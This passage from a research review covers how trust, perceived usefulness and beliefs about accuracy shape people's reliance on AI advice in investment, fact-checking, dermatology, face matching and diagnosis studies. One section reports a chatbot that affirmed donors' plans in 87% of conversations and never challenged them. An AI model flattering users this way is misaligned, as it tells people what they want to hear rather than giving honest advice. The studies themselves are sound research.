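Stakes partly helped. In Study 2, people asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions with stakes and 5.4 without them. In Study 3, the figures were 4.5 and 5.3. People also gave more right answers with stakes in all three studies that tested them. In Studies 3 and 4, stakes led people to say "I don't know" more often, but still far less often than people without AI.

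Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong, but participants had no way of knowing this. When a right answer gains 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI advice and stakes rated their confidence at 73.5 on average, so answering was the right choice given that confidence. Their mistake was to believe the advice, and anyone who assumes that an AI is usually right would make the same mistake on questions chosen to make the AI fail.

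The experiments therefore show how much harm a false belief about accuracy can do, but not how often it arises with current chatbots. When the researchers gave the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. The researchers have not yet tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" responses by as much. With such advice, giving an answer would often be better than saying "I don't know".

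## How well trust and perceived usefulness predict the use of advice

Using AI advice can involve deciding both whether to ask for it and whether to follow it. Most of the experiments so far showed the advice to every participant, so they measured only whether people followed it. Trust and perceived usefulness could affect either decision, and an AI's advice may still sway someone who would never choose to ask for it.

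### Asking for advice and following it

*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) measured both whether people asked for an algorithm's advice and whether they followed it. Participants judged whether other people's statements were lies, and some could ask for the verdict of an algorithm that was more accurate than people. Only about a third of those with this option used it, but they nearly always followed the verdict. They were also more likely to act on the algorithm's accusations of lying than people who were shown the verdict without asking for it.

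When people can choose whether to see the advice,

share of people who follow the advice = share who ask for it × share of those who then follow it

If a third of people ask for advice and 90% of them follow it, the advice determines 30% of decisions. If everyone sees the advice automatically and only 60% follow it, it determines 60%. An adviser that few people would choose to consult can therefore have a large effect once a company shows its advice to everyone.

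The people who asked for advice may have trusted the algorithm more from the start, so their high rate of following it doesn't show that asking makes people more compliant. How often people ask also varies widely. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, participants requested advice on about five questions out of six. Few people wanted a machine's opinion on who was lying, possibly because a false accusation harms someone, unlike a wrong answer about a film.

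### Preferring a human but following the AI

People's choice of adviser poorly predicts whose advice they will follow. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional, with real money at stake. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when they could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. The paper attributes this to people being unsure what an AI can do until they see its recommendations. The preference for ChatGPT's advice weakened when participants saw how their investments were doing along the way, because this distracted them from the quality of the recommendations.

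Kappes and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people. Most participants preferred human advice, but AI advice influenced them just as much. Musso and Kappes (2023) earlier described two experiments of this kind, with 138 and 578 people. Participants said which adviser they preferred, then received either AI or human advice while playing an investment game for money. The game lasted 32 rounds in one experiment and 26 in the other. According to the Ukrainian news site Ракурс, people's sense that the AI's advice was useful outweighed their dislike of AI when they made decisions.

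Other evidence suggests that the preference for human advice does affect behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* describes a meta-analysis which found that people generally prefer human advice when they have to decide whether to act on it, but consider AI advice equally valid when they only evaluate it as bystanders. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment in which bank customers received advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a human together. Involving a human made the advice more persuasive. In a press release, *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025), HEC Paris attributes this to customers feeling more comfortable with their decisions.

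The stakes may explain part of the conflict. The meta-analysis found that people are more open to AI advice when the stakes are low or the decision feels remote, and investing in a game has lower stakes and feels more remote than investing one's own savings. Repetition may also matter, because a player who receives advice in 26 rounds has many chances to judge the advice itself, while someone choosing a health plan once has little to judge the recommendation by except its source.

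### The technology acceptance model

In the technology acceptance model (TAM), which Davis developed in the 1980s, people intend to use a system if they think it is useful and easy to use, and this intention leads them to use it. Ease of use also strengthens the intention indirectly, because easier systems seem more useful. Later versions add other causes, such as trust. In *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping* (Gefen, Karahanna and Straub, 2003), trust makes people more willing to buy from a website, both directly and by making the site seem more useful.

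The model's early support came from strong correlations. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. In Davis's first study from 1989, usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with current use, or 40% of the variation, and ease of use had a correlation of 0.45. In the second study, the correlations with future use were 0.85 and 0.59. But participants reported their own current use and predicted their own future use. People who like to give consistent answers or tend to choose high numbers on any scale would produce some correlation even if usefulness had no effect on what they did.

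Chatbot users' survey answers also predict their intentions much better than their reported use. *Investigating the Impact of User Trust on the Adoption and Use of ChatGPT* (Choudhury and Shamszare, 2023) surveyed 607 American users. Trust accounted for about half of the variation in their intention to use the chatbot. The study's statistical model accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how much they said they used it.

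A change in intention can produce a smaller change in behaviour. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments on many kinds of behaviour and found that interventions that raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed behaviour by 0.36. When one thing affects another only through an intermediate step, the standardised effects multiply, so the overall effect can be weak even when both steps are fairly strong. For example, if trust has an effect of 0.7 on intention and intention has an effect of 0.4 on following advice, trust has an effect of 0.28 on following advice and accounts for about 8% of its variation.

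Many studies of advice measure only whether people intend to follow it. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* describes one in which people received an investment recommendation from either their romantic partner or an AI adviser, and rated how likely they were to follow it. They gave higher ratings when it came from their partner. Emotional trust predicted these ratings much better than trust in the adviser's competence. However, the investment experiments suggest that people's expectations of what they would do can be wrong, since participants chose the human adviser but followed the AI at least as much.

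*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studied an American wealth management platform that introduced an AI assistant in November 2024, linking investors' questions and the assistant's answers to their later trades. Adopting the assistant raised investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced the return that investors could expect to lose through poor diversification, by 0.43 percentage points on average and by 1.01 points among those with the least diversified portfolios. Adopting the assistant therefore changed what investors bought, but trading records don't measure trust, so they can't show whether investors who trusted the assistant more changed their portfolios more.

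### What trust scores predict

A few experiments measure both trust and behaviour. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people check eight claims with help from an AI system. For each claim, participants saw the AI's verdict (true or false), its certainty and, in two of three groups, a written explanation. They could also open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research, with a limit of five minutes per claim. A questionnaire at the end measured their trust in the system.

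Trust correlated with using the AI's verdicts at 0.425, which means it accounted for about 18% of the variation in their use. In Küper and colleagues' study of 223 dermatologists, trust accounted for only 5.8% of the variation in weight of advice.

Küper and colleagues also report that trust accounted for 24.1% of the variation in relative AI reliance, the share of their own errors that doctors corrected when the AI was right, and 21% of the variation in relative self-reliance, the share of their own right answers that they kept when the AI was wrong. These percentages are almost certainly mistakes. In a regression with one predictor,

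share of variation explained = F / (F + residual degrees of freedom)

where F is the test statistic. The paper gives F values of 13.9 and 10.2 with 222 degrees of freedom, so the shares are 5.9% and 4.4%. Their square roots are about 0.24 and 0.21, so the paper seems to have printed correlations as shares of variation.

The last column of the table expresses each correlation as the chance that someone with above-average trust is also above average on the behaviour, assuming both follow a bell curve. A chance of 50% would mean that trust doesn't predict the behaviour.

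| Participants | Behaviour | Correlation with trust | Share of variation | Chance of being above average on the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | using the AI's verdict | 0.43 | 18% | 64% |
| Fact-checkers | using the AI's explanation | 0.26 | 7% | 58% |
| Fact-checkers | using the evidence | −0.29 | 8% | 41% |
| Dermatologists | weight of advice | 0.24 | 6% | 58% |
| Dermatologists | switching to the AI's answer when it was right | 0.24 | 6% | 58% |
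| Dermatologists | keeping their own answer when the AI was wrong | −0.21 | 4% | 43% |

Trust therefore predicts what an individual will do, but only weakly. If a hospital selected doctors with above-average trust scores to find those who rely most on the AI, about four in ten of its choices would be wrong.

Warren and colleagues also report that trust correlated negatively with following the AI within each of their three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35), which seems to contradict the positive correlation overall. Both could be true only if the groups differed greatly in trust and in how often they followed the AI, but there was no detectable difference in either. The three figures are probably correlations between trust and using the evidence, since they average −0.29, exactly the overall correlation between those two.

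The correlation may be stronger among the fact-checkers because of how trust and use were measured, rather than because trust mattered more to them. They gave no answer of their own before seeing the AI's verdict, so someone who would have reached the same verdict alone still counted as using it. Their questionnaire also asked whether they intended to rely on the system, not only what they believed about it, which brings it closer to the behaviour it was meant to predict.

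In both studies, trust may also have resulted partly from reliance. Warren and colleagues measured trust after the task, and the dermatologists' questionnaire asked about a system they had already used. A fact-checker who found that the AI's verdicts matched the documents had good reason both to use the verdicts and to report trusting the system. One participant said they trusted the AI less when its verdict contradicted the evidence.

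#### Trust and wrong advice

Dermatologists who trusted the AI more accepted more of its advice, both right and wrong. For each additional point on the five-point trust scale, they corrected about 5 percentage points more of their own errors when the AI was right, but kept about 7 percentage points fewer of their right answers when it was wrong.

Higher trust changed the doctors' general tendency to accept advice (their response bias) without improving their ability to tell right advice from wrong (their discrimination). This is to be expected from an attitude to the system as a whole. A trust score of 4 out of 5 applies equally to every image, so it doesn't show which of the AI's ratings are wrong. The doctors also received no feedback during the task that could have taught them to trust the AI on some kinds of lesion and doubt it on others.

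More trust could still have raised the doctors' accuracy slightly, because the AI's advice could correct more errors than it could introduce. The AI was right in 1,384 of the cases where a doctor was first wrong, and wrong in 569 of the cases where a doctor was first right. If every doctor had trusted it one point more, and the relationship were causal, they would have corrected about 69 more errors (5% of 1,384) and changed about 40 more right answers to wrong ones (7% of 569). That is a net gain of 29 right answers, or about half a percentage point across all 5,352 cases.

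Trust may also affect how people reach a decision. The fact-checkers who trusted the system more said they used its explanations more often and the evidence less often. One who distrusted it wrote that they had to check its claims. If people check less because they trust a system, trust could make them worse at spotting wrong advice as well as more willing to accept it. The correlation doesn't establish that trust reduces checking, since what people found in the evidence may have lowered their trust.

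### Higher trust and unchanged donations

In one recent experiment, people trusted AI advisers far more than human ones but acted no differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and others received no advice. The final sample was 572 people, including those who acted as advisers.

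Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than the human advisers by 0.92 standard deviations, and its advice as more convincing by 0.91. But donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance. When the chatbot was compared with no advice, the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if it had no effect as under the alternative the researchers tested. This is weak evidence of no effect, so the chatbot may have reduced donations slightly.

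The advisers' suggestions explain part of this result. The chatbot's suggested donations averaged £36.70 and the human advisers' £35.90, so people who fully followed either adviser would have given about the same amount, whichever they trusted more. But this doesn't explain why donations were no higher than without advice. If people had moved far towards these suggestions, average donations should have been above £30, but they were slightly below it. However, the chatbot suggested an amount in only 64% of conversations, and the human advisers in 33%.

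The chatbot may also have earned trust by supporting what people already intended to do, which gave them no reason to change their decisions. It affirmed participants' plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged them. Participants who felt that an adviser agreed with them also considered that adviser less manipulative. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, so in conversation it seems to have adapted to the person it was advising.

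Because the experiment compared groups, it can't rule out that people who trusted their adviser more also moved further towards the suggested amount. Someone planning to give £10 and someone planning to give £60 could both have moved towards £37 while the average hardly changed. People's initial plans accounted for about 69% of the variation in final donations left after allowing for the type of adviser. The advice could still have had some influence, because if everyone moved halfway to the same amount, their initial plans would predict their final donations perfectly.

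Chatbots can change financial decisions considerably when they argue for one option. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's own and disclosed the bank's interest, which gave people a reason to trust it less. The choice of fund has a right answer that some people can't work out alone, unlike the choice of how much to donate, where people know their own wishes better than any adviser does.

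### Why the link is weak

Poor questionnaires are an obvious suspect. Random error in either measure hides part of the true relationship:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the trust score × reliability of the behaviour measure)

Reliability ranges from 0, for a measure that is all random error, to 1, for a measure with none. The dermatologists' trust scale had an estimated reliability of 0.9, and correcting for this raises the share of variation in their behaviour that trust explains only from 5.8% to 6.4%. If the measure of their behaviour over 24 images had a reliability of 0.7, correcting for both would raise the share to about 9%. Random error therefore can't account for most of the variation that trust leaves unexplained, although a reliable scale can still measure something other than trust, such as a general liking for technology.

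The lack of variation in the AI probably matters more, because all the dermatologists used the same system and heard the same accuracy figure. Their trust scores could therefore differ only because of differences between the doctors. In Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating study, higher observed accuracy clearly increased both trust and switching, so the two do move together when the system gets better or worse. But this doesn't prove that trust caused the switching, because seeing a model do well may increase each separately.

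A single trust score taken at the end of the study also can't explain why the same person accepts one recommendation and rejects the next. Much of the fact-checkers' behaviour depended on the particular claim. They used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones. They used 63% of its verdicts when its stated certainty was above 50%, and 47% when it was lower.

The face-photograph experiment showed that self-confidence also predicts the use of advice, with people who are more confident in their own answers giving less weight to an AI's. Among the dermatologists, however, the link between trust and reliance was no weaker when they had placed the slider near one end of the scale, which the researchers interpreted as high confidence. Doctors with more years of experience trusted the AI less and followed it less. The part of this effect that came through lower trust was small,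 at about 0.001 in weight of advice per year. At that rate, thirty more years of practice would lower the weight by about 0.03, compared with an average of roughly 0.1.

Personality had a limited effect. Doctors who were generally inclined to trust technology trusted this AI more and therefore followed it more, but being keen on technology, feeling in control of it and enjoying difficult thinking had no detectable effect on trust or reliance. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who enjoy thinking were best at resisting a chatbot's arguments. The results could differ because an argument gives such people something to examine and a number on a slider doesn't.

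Finally, acting on distrust takes effort. Warren and colleagues put the evidence one click away, and 64% of their participants opened both documents for every claim. Among earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, some found that people clicked on only 10% to 28% of the links, and others found that a smaller share of people clicked at all. A sceptical user will probably check a claim if it takes seconds, but may accept the advice despite the doubts if checking would take half an hour, and so behave just like a user who trusts the system.

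### When perceived usefulness is mistaken

People can find an AI feature useful without it making them rely on the system more. The fact-checkers who received explanations of the AI's verdict rated their usefulness 5.1 out of 7, while those who saw only a restatement of the verdict and certainty rated it 4.7. Yet the groups did not differ detectably in how often they used the AI's verdicts. The explanations seemed fairly useful to participants even when the AI was wrong, averaging 4.6 across all groups, compared with 5.3 when it was right.

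Even experts can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time in their own work. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose whether the programmer could use AI for each task.

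The programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. Doing the tasks barely corrected their expectations, probably because nobody can do the same task both with and without AI and compare the times.

The programmers were wrong about the AI editor saving them time, but they may not have been entirely wrong about its usefulness. Perceived usefulness also includes saving effort, and work that takes longer can still be less tiring. Most of them kept using the editor after the study, as the technology acceptance model would predict from their beliefs.

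The slowdown itself is out of date, because the study used AI tools from early 2025 and today's can do far more. METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested that AI had begun to speed programmers up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable because many programmers were no longer willing to do some of their tasks without AI. The comparison therefore often left out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

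## What happens to joint results when users misjudge accuracy

The programmers who wrongly believed that AI was saving them time kept using it and worked more slowly. A false belief about accuracy can also lower joint performance, but only if it changes what people do. Someone who thinks a system is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 75% will probably follow it. If they are right only 70% of the time on their own, following it is still the better choice.

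### When a false belief costs accuracy

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, describe the choice with three probabilities:

- p_i is the chance that the user is right without help;
- p_e is the chance that the AI is right, as the user believes it to be;
- p_a is the chance that the AI is actually right.

The user follows the AI if p_e is greater than p_i, and keeps their own answer if it is smaller. Users who follow the AI end up with its actual accuracy, p_a, whatever they believed. Those who keep their own answers end up with p_i. A user with a true belief would always get the higher of the two, so

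loss from a false belief = the gap between p_a and p_i, if p_i lies between p_e and p_a; otherwise 0

The table shows three users who are each right 70% of the time without help.

| Case | Believed AI accuracy | Actual AI accuracy | What the user does | Accuracy | Accuracy with a true belief | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful overestimation | 80% | 60% | follows the AI | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
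| Harmful underestimation | 60% | 85% | keeps own answers | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| Harmless error | 95% | 75% | follows the AI | 75% | 75% | none |

The first and third users both overestimate the AI by 20 points, but the third would follow it even with a true belief, so the error doesn't change the result. A much smaller error can lower joint accuracy if the user and the AI are about equally accurate. If the same user thinks a 68% accurate system is 72% accurate, the mistake lowers joint accuracy by 2 points.

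Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz is an extreme case of harmful overestimation, because people believed an AI that was wrong on nearly every question.

The model depends on the strong assumptions that users know their own accuracy and cannot tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. Users therefore follow the AI either always or never.

### Advisers that were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the model on 545 Americans, using transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television game show. In each episode, three contestants claimed to be the same person. The real one had to answer questions truthfully, while the other two could lie. Participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth in each. They then saw an AI's guess and chose whether to submit it or their own. They earned a $3 bonus if their final guess on one randomly chosen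 transcript was right.

The AI's guesses came from a system built on GPT-4 that had picked the right contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers selected transcripts to create three advisers that were right on one, two or three of the five transcripts. They told about half the participants how many their adviser had got right, and told the others only that an AI had made guesses.

| Adviser's accuracy | Did participants know it? | Share of transcripts on which they switched to a different AI guess | Final accuracy | Change from first guesses |
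|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | no | 22% | 26% | −5 points |
| 20% | yes | 14% | 25% | +0.4 points |
| 40% | no | 24% | 38% | −2 points |
| 40% | yes | 17% | 44% | +2 points |
| 60% | no | 25% | 48% | about +10 points |
| 60% | yes | 23% | 46% | about +10 points |

Participants who did not know the accuracy expected their adviser to be right on about three of the five transcripts, whichever adviser they had. This is close to the 67% that people assumed in the face-photograph experiment. Those who expected the AI to be right more often switched to its guesses more often. Extra groups who stated their expectations before seeing any advice, and could earn $1.50 for a correct estimate, also expected about three out of five.

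These expectations explain why knowing the accuracy mattered for some advisers and not for others. The 60% figure matched what people already assumed, so they followed the best adviser about as often whether or not they were told its accuracy. The 20% and 40% figures were lower than people expected, so they followed those advisers less when told their accuracy. When people weren't told the worst adviser's accuracy, its advice made them less accurate than their own first guesses had been.

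The evidence that the figure protected people from the worst adviser is weaker than it looks, because both groups finished with about the same accuracy, 26% without the figure and 25% with it. The group without the figure lost more because it started higher, with about 31% of its guesses right before seeing any advice, compared with 25% for the other group. With the 40% adviser, the benefit appears in the final answers. People who knew the figure were right on 44% of transcripts, compared with 38% for those who didn't.

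The transcripts also differed between advisers, and participants' first guesses were right on 28% of the transcripts for the worst adviser, 41% for the middle one and 37% for the best. Differences in results between advisers therefore reflect both the quality of the advice and the difficulty of the transcripts. Comparing people who had the same adviser, with and without the figure, avoids this problem.

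#### Misjudging oneself

Even when participants knew that the best adviser was right 60% of the time, their final accuracy was only 46%. They would have reached 60% by submitting all of its guesses. Only 37% of their own first guesses were right, but their average confidence in those guesses was about 60%, so the adviser must have seemed no better than they were.

Bhattacharya and colleagues use this confidence as their measure of p_i, which explains why people did not follow the adviser more. But it also shows that the assumption that users know their own accuracy is false here. The switching rule compares users' beliefs about the AI's accuracy and their own, so a user who is right about the AI will still choose wrongly if they misjudge themselves badly enough. In this case, users' misjudgment of their own accuracy lowered the joint result by about 14 points.

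### Discrimination and response bias

Few people follow an AI always or never. They accept some recommendations and reject others, and the result depends on whether they pick the right ones. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, describe this with a model from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. It needs two rates, both measured only in cases where the user's first answer differs from the AI's:

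- H is the share of right recommendations that the user adopts;
- F is the share of wrong recommendations that the user adopts.

If pH is the user's accuracy alone and pA is the AI's, then on yes/no questions

joint accuracy = pH × pA + pH × (1 − pA) × (1 − F) + (1 − pH) × pA × H

The first term covers cases where the user and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the user is right, the AI is wrong and the user keeps their own answer. The third covers cases where the user is wrong, the AI is right and the user switches. The formula assumes that the user and the AI err independently, and that users never change an answer the AI agrees with. If H and F are both 1, joint accuracy equals pA, and if both are 0, it equals pH. These are the two outcomes in Bhattacharya and colleagues' model.

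The two rates give separate measures of discrimination and response bias:

discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

response bias = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discrimination is 0 if the user adopts wrong advice as often as right advice, and it rises as the two rates move apart. A positive response bias means the user tends to reject advice, and a negative one means they tend to accept it.

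#### A worked example

Two hypothetical users are each right 70% of the time without help. The cautious user adopts advice at the average rates Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets. The trusting user adopts far more advice but is no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

| User | H | F | Discrimination | Response bias | Joint accuracy with an 85% AI | Joint accuracy with a 55% AI |
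|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Trusting | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.42 | −1.44 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

For the cautious user with the 85% AI, the three terms are 0.595, 0.084 and 0.087, which add up to 0.766. This is about 8 points lower than the result for a trusting user. With the 55% AI, the trusting user's result is over 11 points lower than the cautious user's. A user who mistakes either system for the other will therefore get a much worse joint result.

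Correcting the mistake has a limited benefit, though. The trusting user reaches 0.85 with the better AI, the same as the AI alone. The cautious user reaches 0.69 with the worse AI, slightly less than the 0.70 they would score by ignoring it. Knowing a system's average accuracy helps users decide how much advice to accept overall, which is a matter of response bias, but not which advice to accept, because the average is the same for every answer.

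Signal detection theory also gives the response bias that leads to the highest joint accuracy:

best response bias = ln[pH × (1 − pA) / ((1 − pH) × pA)] / discrimination

To set their response bias correctly, users need true beliefs about both their own accuracy and the AI's. The next table shows what a user with 70% accuracy could achieve with the best response bias, first with discrimination of 0.4, about the level in the example, and then with much higher discrimination.

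| AI's accuracy alone | Best joint accuracy with discrimination of 0.4 | Best joint accuracy with discrimination of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 70% | 77% |
| 70% | 73% | 81% |
| 85% | 85% | 89% |

Users who are poor at telling good advice from bad, but who judge average accuracy perfectly, can match the more accurate of the two, themselves or the AI, but hardly do better. When the two are about equally accurate, however, even a weak ability to tell good advice from bad adds about 3 points.

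#### How people respond to advice in practice

The ten datasets cover over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. These include doctors who judged skin lesions and colonoscopy videos, and members of the public who judged deepfakes, news headlines and the risk that an offender would be rearrested. The AI was right in 77% of cases on average. When people's first answers differed from the AI's, they adopted 34% of its correct recommendations and rejected 80% of its wrong ones.

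Out of every 100 cases, the AI contradicted a wrong first answer in about 21 and a right one in about 13. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the 21 cases and 20% of the 13, so they gained about 7 right answers and lost about 3, a net gain of between 4 and 5. If they had switched every time the AI disagreed, they would have gained 21 and lost 13, a net gain of 8.

The adoption rates are partly estimates. In some of the studies, one group judged the cases with advice and another judged the same cases without it, so Berger and colleagues inferred the rates from differences between the groups. In the colonoscopy study, doctors saw the videos again at least two weeks after their first judgements and may have changed some answers for reasons unrelated to the AI.

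Discrimination was even lower in two experiments described earlier. It was about 0.04 among the hotel-review participants who saw no explanations, and about −0.2 among the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study, who switched to wrong advice slightly more often than to right advice.

The task determines whether people need better discrimination or only a different response bias. In one of Berger and colleagues' data sets, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 87% accuracy, while people alone managed 51%, close to chance. They could have improved greatly just by accepting more advice. In another, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative with 88% accuracy, compared with 84% for the AI. Their response bias was already close to neutral, so they could gain much only by getting better at recognising wrong advice.

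People who did badly on their own had the most to gain from accepting advice, but Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in response bias between low and high performers. This fits the other evidence that people misjudge their own accuracy, because someone who doesn't know they are worse than average has no reason to accept more advice than average.

### Why people with AI often do worse than the AI alone

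The model helps explain a result that holds across many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone and how well people performed with the AI. To make different tasks comparable, the paper expresses differences in performance in standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' g.

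People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. The second result depended strongly on which of them was better alone.

| Experiments | People with AI compared with the better of people or AI alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People alone better than the AI | +0.46 |
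| AI alone better than people | −0.54 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content, such as text or images | +0.19 (could be chance) |

In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone, and the AI was right 73% of the time. Together they were right 69% of the time, which was worse than the AI alone. In the same experiment, people classifying images of birds were right 81% of the time alone, and the AI was again right 73% of the time. Together they reached 90%, which was better than either alone.

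Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. This is plausible, and the bird result seems to require it, because people who accept advice regardless of its quality can't do better than the more accurate of the two working alone, which was 81%. Some participants in that experiment also saw a description of how accurate the AI was on the type of case they were judging, which may have helped them decide when to trust it.

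However, caution alone would produce a similar pattern of gains and losses. The cautious user in the worked example outperforms both the AI and their own unaided accuracy when the AI's accuracy is between 58% and 74%. With a 65% AI, this user scores about 72%, 2 points more than when working alone. With an 85% AI, the same user falls 8 points short of the AI, even though discrimination is identical in both cases. People who mostly keep their own answers score a little above their own accuracy, which is enough to beat a weaker AI but not a much stronger one.

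The meta-analysis can't show how much of the loss came from false beliefs, because it did not compare experiments by what users believed about accuracy. It found that two common additions, explanations and confidence scores, made no detectable difference to the results on average. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the losses are weak evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and the AI in advance.

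#### Whether generative AI has changed the pattern

Most of these experiments used older systems that classified or predicted. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, and 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

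The loss is therefore at least as large as before, but this estimate uses only 171 of the 1,955 results because most studies did not test the AI alone. The studies that did may differ from the rest. Comparing people with and without AI can show a large benefit without revealing that the AI would have done better by itself.

AI helped people more when it was better at the task than they were. This fits the formula, because a better adviser corrects more errors even for a cautious user. Experiments that divided the work between people and AI also had better joint results. Both comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between those studies could explain the results.

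### When people know that the system is better

In face matching, people can do worse than an AI even when their beliefs about it are roughly correct. The task is to decide whether two photographs of unfamiliar faces show the same person, as a border guard does with a passport. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) had 160 people judge 40 pairs alone and another 40 with help from a simulated face recognition system. The researchers correctly told them that the system was 95% accurate.

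Participants were right on 82% of pairs alone and 91% with the system's help, while the system itself was right on 95%. If the formula's assumptions hold and people were no worse than chance at choosing which advice to follow, they must have adopted between 54% and 72% of the system's correct answers when they initially disagreed with it. They rejected the rest, and so made mistakes they would have avoided by following the system.

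A low opinion of the system is unlikely to explain these mistakes. Before using it, participants estimated its accuracy at 88% on average, and the median estimate was exactly 95%. They underestimated their own accuracy, guessing that they had been right on 64% of the pairs they judged alone. In Bhattacharya and colleagues' model, someone with these beliefs would accept every answer from the system and score 95%. Yet 79% of participants predicted that they would score below 95% with the system's help, as if they expected to overrule it when it was right.

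A likely explanation is that people compare the system's average accuracy with their confidence about the pair in front of them. Someone who thinks they are right 64% of the time overall may still feel certain that two particular photographs show different people. The system didn't report its confidence for individual pairs, so participants could compare that feeling only with its average accuracy. People can't use general beliefs about accuracy to decide such a case unless they also know how often they are wrong when they feel certain.

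However, participants' beliefs about the system did matter. The 130 who said they trusted it improved by a median of 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who did not. Those who thought the system was better than them achieved 60% of their possible improvement, compared with 22% for those who thought they were better. Carragher and colleagues asked these questions before participants used the system, so doing well with it can't have influenced their answers. People who trust such systems may still differ from others in ways that affect how well they do.

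Trust helped in this experiment because the system was highly accurate. With 95% of its advice correct, accepting more of it was bound to help most people. If the system had been less accurate than its users, the same trust would have worsened their results. A hospital or border agency that selected staff for high trust in its system would gain only while the system outperformed them.

A few participants did better than the system, getting every pair right with its help. This shows that some people can correct its errors. But the system made only two errors in each set of 40 pairs, so some of the 160 participants may have caught both and made no mistakes of their own partly by luck.

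### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In most of these experiments, the AI's errors arose naturally, but researchers can measure the effect of errors more directly by inserting them on purpose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that did this with doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). About 70% did so. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received some with serious errors that the researchers had added.

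The doctors who received flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Patel's newsletter *AI-Rx* reports that they averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received sound advice, and that the errors affected three of the six cases. If those three cases account for the whole 11.6-point gap, the doctors lost about 23 points on each. Their first-choice diagnosis was also correct less often, by 18.3 points.

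The doctors in the trial were still misled even though all of them had taken a course on AI, and Patel concludes from this that education is not the problem. But without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm, only that it did not eliminate it.

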